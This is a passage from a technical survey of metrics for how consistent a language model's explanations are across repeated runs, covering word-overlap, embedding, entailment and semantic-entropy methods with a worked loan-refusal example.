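BLEU, ROUGE-L and edit similarity all put R3 above R4, but mainly because R4 gives its two clauses in the opposite order. When the order stays the same and only the "not" is new, every measure scores the contradiction at 0.80 or more. Shukla and colleagues also rely on the fact that a small edit can reverse a claim. To test whether a model's answer depends on a reasoning step, they change one claim in the step and cap the edit distance at 20% of its length.

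### Exact reuse

The strictest measure of similarity in wording is exact reuse, the share of explanations that are identical to another, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. A less strict measure is Self-BLEU, which computes a BLEU score for each text in a set against the others and averages the scores. Researchers usually treat high values of either as a fault because they indicate a lack of variety.

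In *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to explanations of different cases. Six models read descriptions of 937 news events, listed the financial indicators that each event would affect, and explained each link. For direct effects, Llama-3.1-8B reused identical text in 58% of its explanations and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 0.05%. Llama gave the sentence "Investors seek safe-haven assets, increasing gold demand" for 87 events. One of these was Russia's announcement in February 2022 of a partial troop withdrawal from the Ukrainian border, which a market analyst linked to *cooling* demand for gold.

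A model that explains 87 events with the same sentence would probably also repeat that sentence across runs on any one event. Its consistency score would be close to 1, though the sentence has little to do with that particular event.

### Requiring several measures at once

Each surface measure has its own quirks, so an evaluator might require a pair of answers to score well on several. Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, built such an algorithm and tested it on 40 cybersecurity questions. Of these, 33 asked for information and 7 described a situation and asked what to do. A model answers each question several times, and the algorithm scores every pair of answers from 0 to 100 on the Jaccard index, cosine similarity, Levenshtein similarity and Sequence Matcher, a Python routine that finds the longest run two texts share and then looks for further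 matches on either side.

The lowest of three threshold settings requires 70 on Jaccard and cosine and 20 on the other two measures, which penalize differences in word order more. The highest requires 90 on Jaccard and cosine and 60 on the other two. A pair passes if it reaches the threshold on a chosen number of the four measures. A question passes if 80% of its pairs pass, and a model counts as consistent if 80% of its questions pass.

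The outcome depends heavily on that number. On the information questions at the lowest setting, most models passed when one, two or three measures were required, but none passed when all four were. At the highest setting, no model passed at all. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 90 on Jaccard and 89 on cosine, but 47 on Levenshtein and 30 on Sequence Matcher.

A Jaccard score of 90 is surprisingly high for free text. The program may have compared sets of characters, which are nearly the same for any two English paragraphs, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't specify the unit. They suggest that Jaccard and cosine measure consistency of information, and that the two order-sensitive measures capture consistency of explanation. The loan example is evidence against this, since R1 and R4 score 0.85 and 0.94 on Jaccard and cosine but disagree about the debt ratio.

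Combining the measures doesn't help with that pair either. If all four work on whole words, R1 and R4 score 85, 94, 29 and 50 and pass every threshold at the lowest setting, while R1 and R2 fail every one. Adding measures reduces error only when they make different mistakes, and all four of these count a paraphrase as a large change and a "not" as a small one.

The study also shows that a model can be consistent without giving good answers. Two older models, Bloom and Meta's OPT, returned the same answer every time but ranked last when the other models judged whether answers were correct. When asked about the "CIA triad", a standard term for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, OPT described the Central Intelligence Agency.

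### From words to embeddings

To compute an embedding-based score, the evaluator uses a neural network called an encoder to turn each explanation into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The evaluator then computes the cosine for each pair with the formula above, using embeddings in place of word counts, and averages over the pairs. A cosine of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles.

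A cosine score can compare either wording or embeddings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used cosine to compare models' explanations of their answers to statistics questions, but computed it on word counts with extra weight for rare words (TF–IDF), so its averages of about 0.5 measure similarity of vocabulary.

Embeddings should fix the failure on R1 and R2. Developers train many encoders on pairs of paraphrases, so these encoders place "the credit history is short" and "record of borrowing is brief" close together even though the two share only the word "is". However, *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that what an encoder treats as similar depends entirely on its training, and that an encoder that places paraphrases close together may not do so for a question and its answer.

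There is decent evidence that embeddings capture more than wording. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) used them to compare 64 solutions to each of 60 competition mathematics problems. A separate language model then judged whether both solutions in a pair took the same approach, for pairs from the top and bottom thirds by cosine similarity. Its judgments matched the cosine ranking for 83.9% of pairs. It found different approaches in 90.6% of the low-similarity pairs, but the same approach in only 77.2% of the high-similarity pairs. The remaining high-similarity pairs would inflate a consistency score, because their embeddings are similar even though their approaches differ.

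BERTScore is a compromise between matching words and comparing whole texts. An encoder gives every token its own embedding, which depends on the surrounding words. For each token in the first text, the program finds the token in the second with the highest cosine, and averages these best matches. It then does the same in the other direction:

P = average over tokens i in the first text of the highest cosine with any token in the second

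R = average over tokens j in the second text of the highest cosine with any token in the first

BERTScore = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Matching by embeddings can pair "brief" with "short", so a paraphrase gets credit that it would not get from ROUGE-L, as *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) notes. But averaging over tokens limits the effect of any single word. In a text of 14 tokens, a "not" with no counterpart lowers one of the two averages by only one fourteenth, apart from its effect on the embeddings of neighbouring tokens.

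### Negation

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested whether encoders can distinguish a sentence's paraphrase from its negation. The test took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. In one pair, people rated the similarity between "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and a close paraphrase at 0.96. One encoder gave the paraphrase a cosine similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Of the nine encoders in this example, eight scored the negation higher than the paraphrase and one scored them equally.

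This example is worse than average. Across all the pairs that people had rated as close paraphrases, eight encoders scored the paraphrase as closer than the negation 77% of the time. When people had rated the second sentence as only roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8), the encoders did so about half the time. A harder test offered three candidate paraphrases that mixed negations with antonyms, such as "not short" for "long". The same encoders were correct 59% of the time, against 33% for guessing. One built on a larger language model reached 82%, but another of about the same size reached only 59%, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

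Cao traces the weakness to what people mean by similarity. The usual rating scale mostly measures topic, and a sentence and its negation have the same topic. The embeddings do contain some information about negation. Giving more weight to the dimensions that separated negations from paraphrases raised accuracy on the easier test from 77% to 82%, but lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point.

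Embedding similarity may be even less sensitive to a change in meaning in longer texts, because one word is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a 44-word sentence about grants for scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

An encoder may well therefore score R1 and R4 as more similar than R1 and R2, though one that handles negation well might not. An evaluator can check by running a few handwritten negations through the encoder before using it. Because encoders can miss negation, Shukla and colleagues use entailment instead of cosine similarity.

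Embeddings can also make distinct reasons look alike when they are of the same kind. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) notes that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have high embedding similarity, and reports that plain word overlap did better than embeddings at matching instructions to their originals. An encoder might likewise place a short credit history close to a missed payment because both are weaknesses in a credit record, even though an applicant would have to address them in quite different ways.

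### What a cosine of 0.66 means

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains that trained encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts get a large positive cosine rather than one near 0, and its level depends on the encoder. The effect is strongest in encoders that haven't been tuned for comparing sentences. In *MoganBert-TR* (2026), random pairs of Turkish sentences had average cosines between 0.78 and 0.98 in four such encoders. Tuned encoders vary too. For sentence pairs that people had rated as dissimilar, Cao found cosines between 0.2 and 0.8 with most encoders, but between 0.6 and 1 with the E5 family. A score of 0.66 could therefore indicate real similarity with one encoder but be near the bottom of the range with another.

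One response is to calibrate each cosine by converting it into the similarity rating that people would typically give such a pair. This makes the numbers easier to interpret. But if the conversion always turns a higher cosine into a higher rating, the order of the pairs doesn't change, so a contradiction that scored above a paraphrase will still score above it.

Calibration also doesn't solve the main problem with comparing explanations, which is that the texts are always related. Two refusals of different loan applications are both about lending, come from the same model, and may both begin "Denied because", so they would score well above random sentences even if they gave entirely different reasons. The evaluator can correct for this by using such pairs as the baseline. This involves collecting explanations of *other* cases that received the same verdict and computing their average similarity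 to the explanations under test. That average then replaces the chance level in the correction used for lists of factors, with 1 as the maximum.

If the same-case mean is 0.66 and the other-case mean is 0.60, the corrected score is 0.15. If the other-case mean is 0.30 instead, the corrected score is 0.51. The other cases need to have the same verdict as the case being scored, because approvals and refusals use different stock phrases. Including approvals when scoring refusals would lower the other-case mean and make the refusals look more specific to their case than they are.

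*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) shows why a similarity score needs a baseline. The study converted language models' diagnostic reasoning into graphs and scored how similar the graphs were. Pairs from groups of similar cases averaged 0.456, and pairs of dissimilar cases averaged 0.458. Without the second figure, the first might be mistaken for moderate agreement. The structural parts of the score were high for both, probably because every case used the same prompt and the same set of categories. The study compared graphs from different patients, but the same kind of baseline also works for embeddings and for repeated runs on one patient.

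The study also measured a ceiling of 0.593, the score between graphs that two different extractors built from the same reasoning text. Setting the maximum to 1 in the correction can therefore be too demanding for a score that depends on an extractor.

### Eight runs over 44 questions

*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* reports a mean cosine of 0.664 for its eight DeepSeek runs but gives no baseline of this kind. The model answered a questionnaire about how a simulation of a department store used data, with at most 100 words per answer. Its consistency depended on the type of question.

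| Type of question | Mean cosine over 28 pairs of runs |
|---|---|
| Publication reference (one question) | 0.921 |
| Descriptive ("what", "which") | 0.750 |
| Evaluative | 0.586 |
| Explanatory ("why", "explain") | 0.551 |

The researchers call the drop of 0.199 from descriptive to explanatory questions the "justification penalty". They found nearly the same drop, 0.192, when they compared four models with one another. They suggest that the drop occurs because descriptive answers stay close to specific passages, while explanatory questions leave more room for different answers.

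That is plausible, and it suggests that explanations are among the less repeatable things a model writes. But the gap could have other causes. Descriptive answers repeat the names of data sources and methods, which keeps their embeddings close, while two accounts of the same reason can differ a lot in phrasing. The researchers treat cosine similarity only as a coarse indicator of shared topic. Comparing answers to different "why" questions about the same paper would give a floor for the similarity of explanatory answers. Doing the same with "what" questions would give a floor for descriptive ones, and the two floors would show whether the gap remains once they are taken into account. The model was also explaining choices made by the simulation's designers, so the figure of 0.551 doesn't apply directly to a model's explanation of its own decision, such as refusing a loan.

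### Topic, template, length and style

Explanations that support different judgements can still score as similar because they discuss the same topic. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* had seven models grade 30 student essays and compared each model's rationale with a human rater's for the same essay. For six of the seven models, the average cosine similarity was higher when the model's grade was one point away from the human's than when the grades matched (0.62 against 0.57 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The paper's discussion states the opposite, that similarity was consistently higher for matching grades. Each group had at most 19 essays, so the differences may be noise, but they give no sign that cosine similarity detects agreement on the grade.

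A shared template adds similarity unrelated to the case. R3 and R4 have no reason in common, but opening both with "Denied because" raises their word Jaccard from 0.40 to 0.47.

Length affects both word overlap and embedding similarity. An explanation with 12 distinct words can't have a word Jaccard above 0.2 with one that has 60, even if the longer one contains all 12. Encoders have a maximum input length. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* sets it at 512 tokens, and if an encoder cuts off the rest, two long explanations that first differ after that point get a perfect score. Encoding each sentence separately and averaging the embeddings avoids this truncation. But the method in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* gives more weight to sentences close to the average, so an unusual sentence, which may contain the one reason that differs, counts for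 a little less.

BERTScore can overrate fluent, generic text. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of systems that try to reconstruct language from brain recordings, found that fixed outputs that ignored the recording still got respectable scores. A similarly generic explanation would be telling a rejected loan applicant that their financial profile doesn't meet the lending criteria.

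Style also has a measurable effect on similarity scores. In *Beyond Accuracy*, explanations by different Anthropic models had an average word-count cosine of 0.614, compared with 0.481 for models from different developers. Zuo and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested varied their wording more than human writers did, but that each model's explanations were more alike in syntax and meaning than the human ones were. In the department-store study, four models' answers averaged 0.586 with one another and 0.497 with a human expert's. The researchers attributed this gap largely to style rather than to different information. A lender could raise its score by instructing the model to open and close every refusal with the same two sentences, even if the reasons in between varied as much as before.

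## Entailment and contradiction between explanations

An embedding-based metric can score a contradiction higher than a paraphrase because both share a topic with the original text. Entailment is a stricter relation than similarity, and natural language inference (NLI) is the task of detecting it automatically. An NLI classifier takes two texts, the premise and the hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

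Entailment depends on the order of the texts. "The debt ratio is 48%, above the limit of 40%" entails "the debt ratio is too high", but the reverse pair is neutral, because a ratio can be too high without being 48%. Most metrics based on NLI therefore treat two texts as equivalent only if each entails the other.

A careful reader would say R1 and R2 entail each other. R3 is neutral towards both, since an applicant can have a high debt ratio, a short credit history and a missed payment all at once. R4 contradicts the other three, which all give the debt ratio as a reason.

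The match between R1 and R2 depends on context. R2 never mentions that the lender refused the loan, so on its own it doesn't entail R1. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) met the same problem with short answers in *Semantic Uncertainty*. "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when it is read as an answer to "What is the capital of France?", so they gave the classifier the question together with each answer. An evaluator can likewise put the case and the verdict before each explanation.

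### Grouping whole explanations

Kuhn and colleagues wanted to know when a model's answers vary in meaning and not only in wording. Their program takes the texts one at a time. The first text opens a group. The program compares each later text with the first member of every existing group, in both directions, and adds it to a group if the two texts entail each other. If no group fits, the text opens a new one. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups, which Kuhn and colleagues call semantic entropy. If p(g) is the share of texts in group g,

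entropy = −(sum over all groups of p(g) × log₂ p(g))

The entropy is 0 if all N texts fall into one group and log₂ N if each text is in its own group. The loan explanations form the groups {R1, R2}, {R3} and {R4}, with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.5 bits out of a possible 2. Dividing the entropy by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a consistency score of 0.25.

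That formula uses only how often each group occurs, whereas in the original version p(g) is the total probability the model assigns to the texts in the group. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the original version with three answers that have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two merge and the entropy falls to 0.33. These entropies are in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats), and published values are comparable only if they use the same units.

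Probabilities are awkward to use for explanations because each additional token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, so a long explanation has a far smaller probability than a short one with the same meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compensate by averaging the log-probability over the tokens, but acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification. They also introduced the frequency-only version, discrete semantic entropy, which requires only the texts and performed about as well.

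They tested whether entropy could identify wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the probability that a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as different. Grouping answers by meaning therefore helps identify the wrong ones, at least when the answers are one sentence long.

Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also apply semantic entropy to explanations in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*. They ask a model several times whether one variable causes another, and each response contains a label, such as "plausible", and a causal explanation. They compute semantic entropy from the explanations and use it to decide how much to trust the model's judgment. A model could therefore be trusted less for giving the same label with different mechanisms, even if all the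 mechanisms are real.

With few samples, discrete semantic entropy comes out too low, because it leaves out the groups that no sample happened to hit. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, treat this like the problem of estimating how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. One of the estimators they build on is

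estimated number of groups = k ÷ (1 − f/n)

where k is the number of groups in the sample, f the number with a single member, and n the number of texts. For the loan explanations this gives 3 ÷ (1 − 2/4), or 6. That is a rough figure from only four runs, but it suggests that the model has about three more explanations that the evaluator hasn't yet collected. The formula fails when every text has its own group, since it then divides by zero, and McCabe and colleagues switch to a different estimator in that case. On a set of biomedical questions, their correction cut the mean squared error of ten-sample estimates from between 1.64 and 2.04 to between 0.69 and 0.83, depending on the model. They took the entropy of 100 samples as the true value.

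A larger problem for explanations is that grouping is all or nothing. R3 shares a reason with R1, but this overlap doesn't affect the entropy. If R3 instead read "Denied because the applicant is unemployed", it would still have its own group and the entropy would still be 1.5 bits. The entropy is also the same whether R4 contradicts the other explanations or merely differs from them.

Kernel language entropy, a variant that McCabe and colleagues describe, does distinguish contradiction from mere difference. It scores each direction of a pair 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, then averages the two scores. R1 gets 1 with R2, 0.5 with R3 and 0 with R4, which is the order an applicant would want. But two explanations with no reasons in common are also neutral, so they get 0.5 too. And a single contradicted claim would make two texts contradictory even if they agreed on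 nine others.

### Comparing explanations step by step

Tanneru and colleagues avoid the all-or-nothing problem by comparing single steps. They asked GPT models to number the steps of their reasoning, so they didn't need a separate program to split the text. A step has a partner if it and some step in the other explanation entail each other, and the agreement between explanations A and B is

agreement = (steps in A with a partner in B + steps in B with a partner in A) ÷ (steps in A + steps in B)

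As they did with rank agreement, Tanneru and colleagues average this over comparisons with the original explanation. They count each match as 1 or 0 instead of using the classifier's probabilities, so that the score doesn't depend on how well calibrated the probabilities are. Their results changed little when they used other entailment classifiers. They also asked the models how confident they were in their explanations, but the replies averaged 94%, too close to 100% to be of much use. Agreement was more informative, and on most datasets it rose with a measure of faithfulness.

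If each reason in the loan example is a step, R1 and R3 have four steps in total. The two about the debt ratio are partners, so the pair scores 0.5. R1 and R4 also have four steps in total, and they score 0.5 because the two about the credit history are partners. The score is therefore the same whether the second explanation only adds a different reason, as R3 does, or denies one of R1's reasons, as R4 does.

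The classifier has already produced the missing information, because it labels pairs of steps as contradictions as well as entailments. An evaluator can count those labels separately:

contradiction rate = (steps in A that B contradicts + steps in B that A contradicts) ÷ (steps in A + steps in B)

R1 and R3 have a contradiction rate of 0. R1 and R4 have a rate of 0.5, because their steps about the debt ratio contradict each other. Reporting the entailment and contradiction rates separately is better than subtracting one from the other, because subtraction would give R1 and R4 a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as two unrelated explanations.

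Contradiction rates can depend on how the prompt is worded. "The debt ratio is too high" and "a payment was missed" are compatible, but "the main reason is the debt ratio" and "the main reason is a missed payment" are not. If the prompt asks for the main reason, a change of reason becomes a contradiction, so rates from different prompts may not be comparable.

The step-level formula also lets several steps share one partner, so repetition can raise the score. If R1 stated the debt ratio twice in different words, three of the five steps across R1 and R3 would have partners, and the score would rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

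### Claims in order

The score that Shukla and colleagues propose for mathematical reasoning, conditional reasoning stability, likewise works on parts of a text. A program splits each explanation behind the most common answer into an ordered list of claims and standardizes numbers, units and variable names. An NLI classifier then supplies the probability that one claim entails another, and the distance between claims c and c′ is

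distance(c, c′) = 1 − ½ × (P(c entails c′) + P(c′ entails c))

Next, the program aligns the two lists without reordering either, choosing the alignment with the smallest total distance. Each matched pair adds its distance to the total, and each unmatched claim adds 1. Dividing the total by the length of the longer list gives a distance between explanations from 0 to 1. Stability is 1 minus the average of that distance over all pairs of explanations.

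The order requirement makes sense for a proof, where later steps rest on earlier ones, but not for a list of reasons. R1 gives the debt ratio first and R2 gives the credit history first, so aligning either reason leaves the other unmatched in both lists. The total cost is 2 and the distance is 1, so a perfect paraphrase scores 0. The table is for an ideal classifier whose probabilities are always 0 or 1.

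| Pair | Whole texts | Step agreement | Contradiction rate | Conditional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1–R2 | mutual entailment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R1–R3 | neutral | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R1–R4 | contradiction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R2–R3 | neutral | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| R2–R4 | contradiction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R3–R4 | contradiction | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The stability scores are identical to the scores for rank agreement between factor lists, and for the same reason. If the program could match claims in any order, the stability scores would equal the step agreement scores, but they would still not separate R3 from R4. The distance uses only the probability of entailment, so a claim that contradicts another adds as much distance as one on a different subject.

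Conditional stability penalizes differences in detail less than Tanneru and colleagues' rule does. "The debt ratio is 48%, above the limit of 40%" entails "the debt ratio is too high", but the second claim does not entail the first, so conditional stability puts them at a distance of 0.5 and gives them half credit. Tanneru and colleagues' rule gives them no credit because it requires entailment in both directions.

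### Differences in detail

A more detailed text entails a less detailed version of it, but not the reverse, so a strict test of mutual entailment treats every difference in detail as a difference in meaning. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when a television service was launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Their program put the two answers in separate groups and rated the model as uncertain, although the exact day probably didn't matter.

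NLI classifiers also reject pairs that mean the same thing. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The classifiers gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. For pairs of a full sentence and a bare name, the average was 0.27. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two accurate accounts of heating ice that fail the test because they present the information in a different order.

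That paper recommends the average cosine similarity of the texts instead, but this can be high even when the texts contradict each other. When Hoche and colleagues rewrote correct answers so that only the key fact changed, a general-purpose encoder gave the original and rewritten answers an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

Explanations vary in detail more than short answers do, because one run may quote figures from the application and another may not. If R1 had quoted the ratio of 48%, it would no longer be equivalent to R2. Each of the four loan explanations would then be in its own group, and the entropy would rise to its maximum of 2 bits, even though the model's reasons hadn't changed.

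Accepting entailment in one direction would fix this but create a worse problem. All four loan explanations entail "Denied because of weaknesses in the application", so that sentence would match all of them, including R1 and R4, which contradict each other. Half credit for one-way entailment, as in conditional stability, is probably the best compromise, though it still gives that vague sentence some credit against every explanation.

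### Groups that depend on the order of the texts

Comparing each new text with only one member of a group is safe if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Sameness of meaning is transitive, but a classifier's judgments might not be. Suppose three runs give the reasons "the credit history is short" (A), "there is little credit history" (B) and "she has hardly borrowed before" (C), and the classifier accepts A with B and B with C but rejects A with C. If B comes first, A and C both join it and the entropy is 0. If A comes first, B joins it but C forms its own group, and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

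Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups can depend on the order of comparison, but say this caused no noticeable trouble because most of the pairs they inspected were clear-cut. Chejarla (2026) points out in *Anchor and Check* that any matching rule that tolerates small differences has the same weakness. For example, a rule might match "2000" with both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which don't match each other. Explanations probably produce more borderline pairs than trivia answers do, since each contains several claims that can be slightly off.

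An evaluator can shuffle the texts a few times and check whether the entropy changes. A simpler method is to skip the groups and report the share of pairs that entail each other, which doesn't depend on the order. That share is two out of three in the credit-history example and one out of six for the loan explanations. Comparing every pair of ten explanations in both directions takes 90 comparisons, whereas grouping them takes only 18 if they all match the first.

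### Long explanations

Most evidence on how well entailment classifiers group model outputs comes from short texts. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand on each of two question-answering datasets and found the classifier right about 93% and 95% of the time. In a further check of 100 answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5, many of them nonsensical, its accuracy dropped to 61%. The answers in Farquhar and colleagues' main test averaged 96 characters. The loan explanations are about that long, but a model that reasons at length can write several paragraphs.

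Even a perfect classifier would have trouble grouping long explanations. Suppose that each claim in one explanation has a 90% chance of having a counterpart in the next, independently of the others. Both claims in a two-claim explanation would then have counterparts 81% of the time, but all ten claims in a ten-claim explanation would have them only 35% of the time. As explanations get longer, nearly every text is placed in its own group and the entropy is close to its maximum, even when the explanations agree on almost everything.

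Farquhar and colleagues encountered this problem in paragraph-long biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. A regenerated sentence might describe the person's family one time and profession the next, so the versions differed without contradicting each other. The researchers therefore split each biography into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

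This works for checking facts, but it changes what the score measures when the text is an explanation. A model might say that the debt ratio is too high every time it is asked directly about the applicant's debts, yet cite that ratio as a reason for refusal in only half of its explanations. The entropy of its replies would be 0, so an evaluator would miss the inconsistency that matters to the applicant. For explanations, it is better to split the original texts into claims and compare those, as the step-level metrics do.

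### How often classifiers merge texts wrongly

A classifier can also err in the other direction by merging texts that mean different things, which makes a model look more consistent than it is. In November 2026, Chejarla audited the merges made by a small NLI classifier, which had compared about 297,000 pairs of short answers from two question-answering datasets and merged 9,812 of them. One person judged a random sample of 200 merged pairs and found 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. With a sample of that size, the true rate of clear errors could plausibly be from 5% to 13%.

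Ten of the 16 errors involved pairs of short proper nouns or similar names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi". Chejarla expects a larger classifier to avoid most of these. Replacing exact matching with the entailment classifier also made every agreement-based method worse at detecting wrong answers on those datasets, by 1.1 to 2.6 points on a scale of 100.

The audit provides little evidence of how well the classifier works on explanations. Explanations rarely consist of a single name, and a classifier is more likely to misjudge them by overlooking one differing claim among several that agree. The audit also covered only pairs that the classifier had merged, so it gives no estimate of how many equivalent pairs the classifier kept apart. An evaluator who wants to use entailment on explanations needs to check a sample of both merged and unmerged pairs by hand.

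### Language models as judges of equivalence

A general-purpose language model can replace the NLI classifier. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers, and asked whether the first answer entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. They preferred it to a dedicated classifier because its judgments agreed well with human judgments. McCabe and colleagues later found that the two approaches performed about equally well on short answers.

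Language models can accept much longer texts. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, used GPT-4o-mini to group responses of up to 1,000 tokens on subjects such as vaccination and immigration. Five models each answered 360 prompts six times. Min and colleagues treated high consistency as a warning sign, flagging a model for review if its responses were unusually uniform and most of the other models disagreed with it.

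Their cut-off for a uniform set was an entropy of 0.3. A single response outside the main group gives 0.45 by their formula, using natural logarithms, so a set counted as uniform only if the judge put all six responses in one group. Two essays of several hundred words almost never strictly entail each other, because each is bound to include some detail the other lacks, so the judge was probably grouping responses that took the same position, whatever reasons they gave. This works for finding one-sided answers, but the same judge might put all four loan explanations in one group because they all support refusal.

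An evaluator can state the intended rule in the prompt, for example by asking whether two explanations give the same reasons, regardless of how much detail they include. The evaluator can then use a few test pairs to check that the judge follows the rule. The judge should accept R1 paired with R2, or with a version that quotes the debt ratio, and reject R1 paired with R3 or R4. Running the judge more than once is worthwhile, as it is with a model that extracts factors.

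### The argument for factual equivalence

In September 2026, Hoche and colleagues argued that entailment is the wrong test, and that a comparison should instead establish whether two answers state the same fact in reply to the question, regardless of their length. In their view, methods of this family have two separable parts, one that compares pairs of answers and one that combines the comparisons into a score. Researchers have put most of their effort into the second part and borrowed the first from tools built for other purposes.

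They trained an encoder to judge whether two answers to a question are equivalent. To get training data, they sampled repeated answers to factual questions from Llama-3.1-8B and had another model mark each answer right or wrong. They then trained the encoder to place the embeddings of two right answers closer together than those of a right and a wrong answer. The encoder takes the question and an answer as input, and two answers count as equivalent if the cosine of their embeddings is above 0.5.

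Swapping this encoder into existing methods improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 comparisons. The probability of ranking a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one rose from 0.68 for the best existing method to 0.76. The encoder was also about 30 times faster than NLI, because it processes each answer once instead of processing every pair of answers. Leaving out the question lowered the probability only from 0.76 to 0.74, so most of the gain came from training on the right kind of pairs.

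This is good evidence that strict entailment is too demanding for short factual answers. The encoder won't transfer directly to explanations, because its training assumes that all right answers to a question are equivalent. A question such as "Why did the lender refuse this loan?" can have several different right answers. If the applicant has a high debt ratio, a short credit history and a missed payment, R1 and R3 may both be right, and an encoder trained this way would learn to treat them as equivalent. Shukla and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics, where two different proofs can support one answer.

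Fixing the question does carry over if the questions are narrower. The answer to "Was the debt ratio a reason for the refusal?" is yes under R1, R2 and R3 and no under R4. The answer to "Was the credit history a reason?" is yes under R1, R2 and R4 and undetermined under R3. Comparing explanations question by question ignores differences in detail and distinguishes denying a factor from omitting it. It amounts to listing factors and their directions using a language model instead of a keyword search.

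### Brief, general and evenly detailed explanations

Explanations that make few specific claims get better scores on all the metrics in this family. If the model wrote "Denied because the application does not meet our criteria" four times, the entropy would be 0, step agreement and conditional stability would both be 1, and there would be no contradictions. Short explanations also score better because they contain fewer claims that could conflict or fail to match. Under strict mutual entailment, scores also improve when explanations have the same level of detail, so a lender could improve its score by telling the model to give exactly two reasons and no figures.

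A contradiction rate adds an incentive to omit information. R4 conflicts with the other explanations because it states that the debt ratio is not too high. If it stopped after "the credit history is short", the average contradiction rate for the four explanations would fall from 0.25 to 0, and average step agreement would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. But the applicant would no longer learn that, according to this run, paying down debt wouldn't help.

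## Agreement between explanations on related inputs

Factor overlap, similarity and entailment compare explanations of a single case, but an explanation also implies something about other cases. If a model refuses a loan because "the debt ratio is too high", it should also refuse a similar applicant with the same ratio. If it approves that applicant, the explanation was at best incomplete, even if the model repeated it word for word in every run. Similarly, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in a summary of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a hiring model claiming to ignore gender should reach the same decision when the applicant's gender is switched.

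Evaluators check such implications on related inputs, which differ from the original case in a known way. There are three kinds of test:

- In a paraphrase test, the evaluator rewords the case without changing any facts and checks whether the explanation stays the same.
- In a contradiction test, the evaluator looks for two related inputs whose explanations can't both be true.
- In a prediction test, the evaluator changes the facts and checks whether the original explanation predicts the model's new verdict.

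### Rewording the case

A paraphrase test can use an existing metric. The evaluator changes "48% of her income goes on debt" to "her debt payments take up 48% of what she earns", collects explanations of both versions, and scores pairs containing one explanation from each. Because explanations vary between runs even when the wording is identical, these scores need a baseline. For the four loan explanations, the baseline is a mean Jaccard score of 0.44. If the mixed pairs also average 0.44, the rewording made no difference. If they average 0.20, the model's reasons depend partly on the application's wording.

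Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, applied the same idea to models' reports about their own state. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and rated their strain from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool that was described as relieving "elevated processing strain" but had no effect on the task. Their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after they used it, and all four models showed smaller drops after a neutrally described status check. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to how the task was going, although they were reports of a state and not reasons for a verdict. Szeider also accepts that the wording may have changed some internal state that the models then reported accurately.

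Stock reasons can pass a paraphrase test, just as they can score well across repeated runs.

### Searching for contradictions

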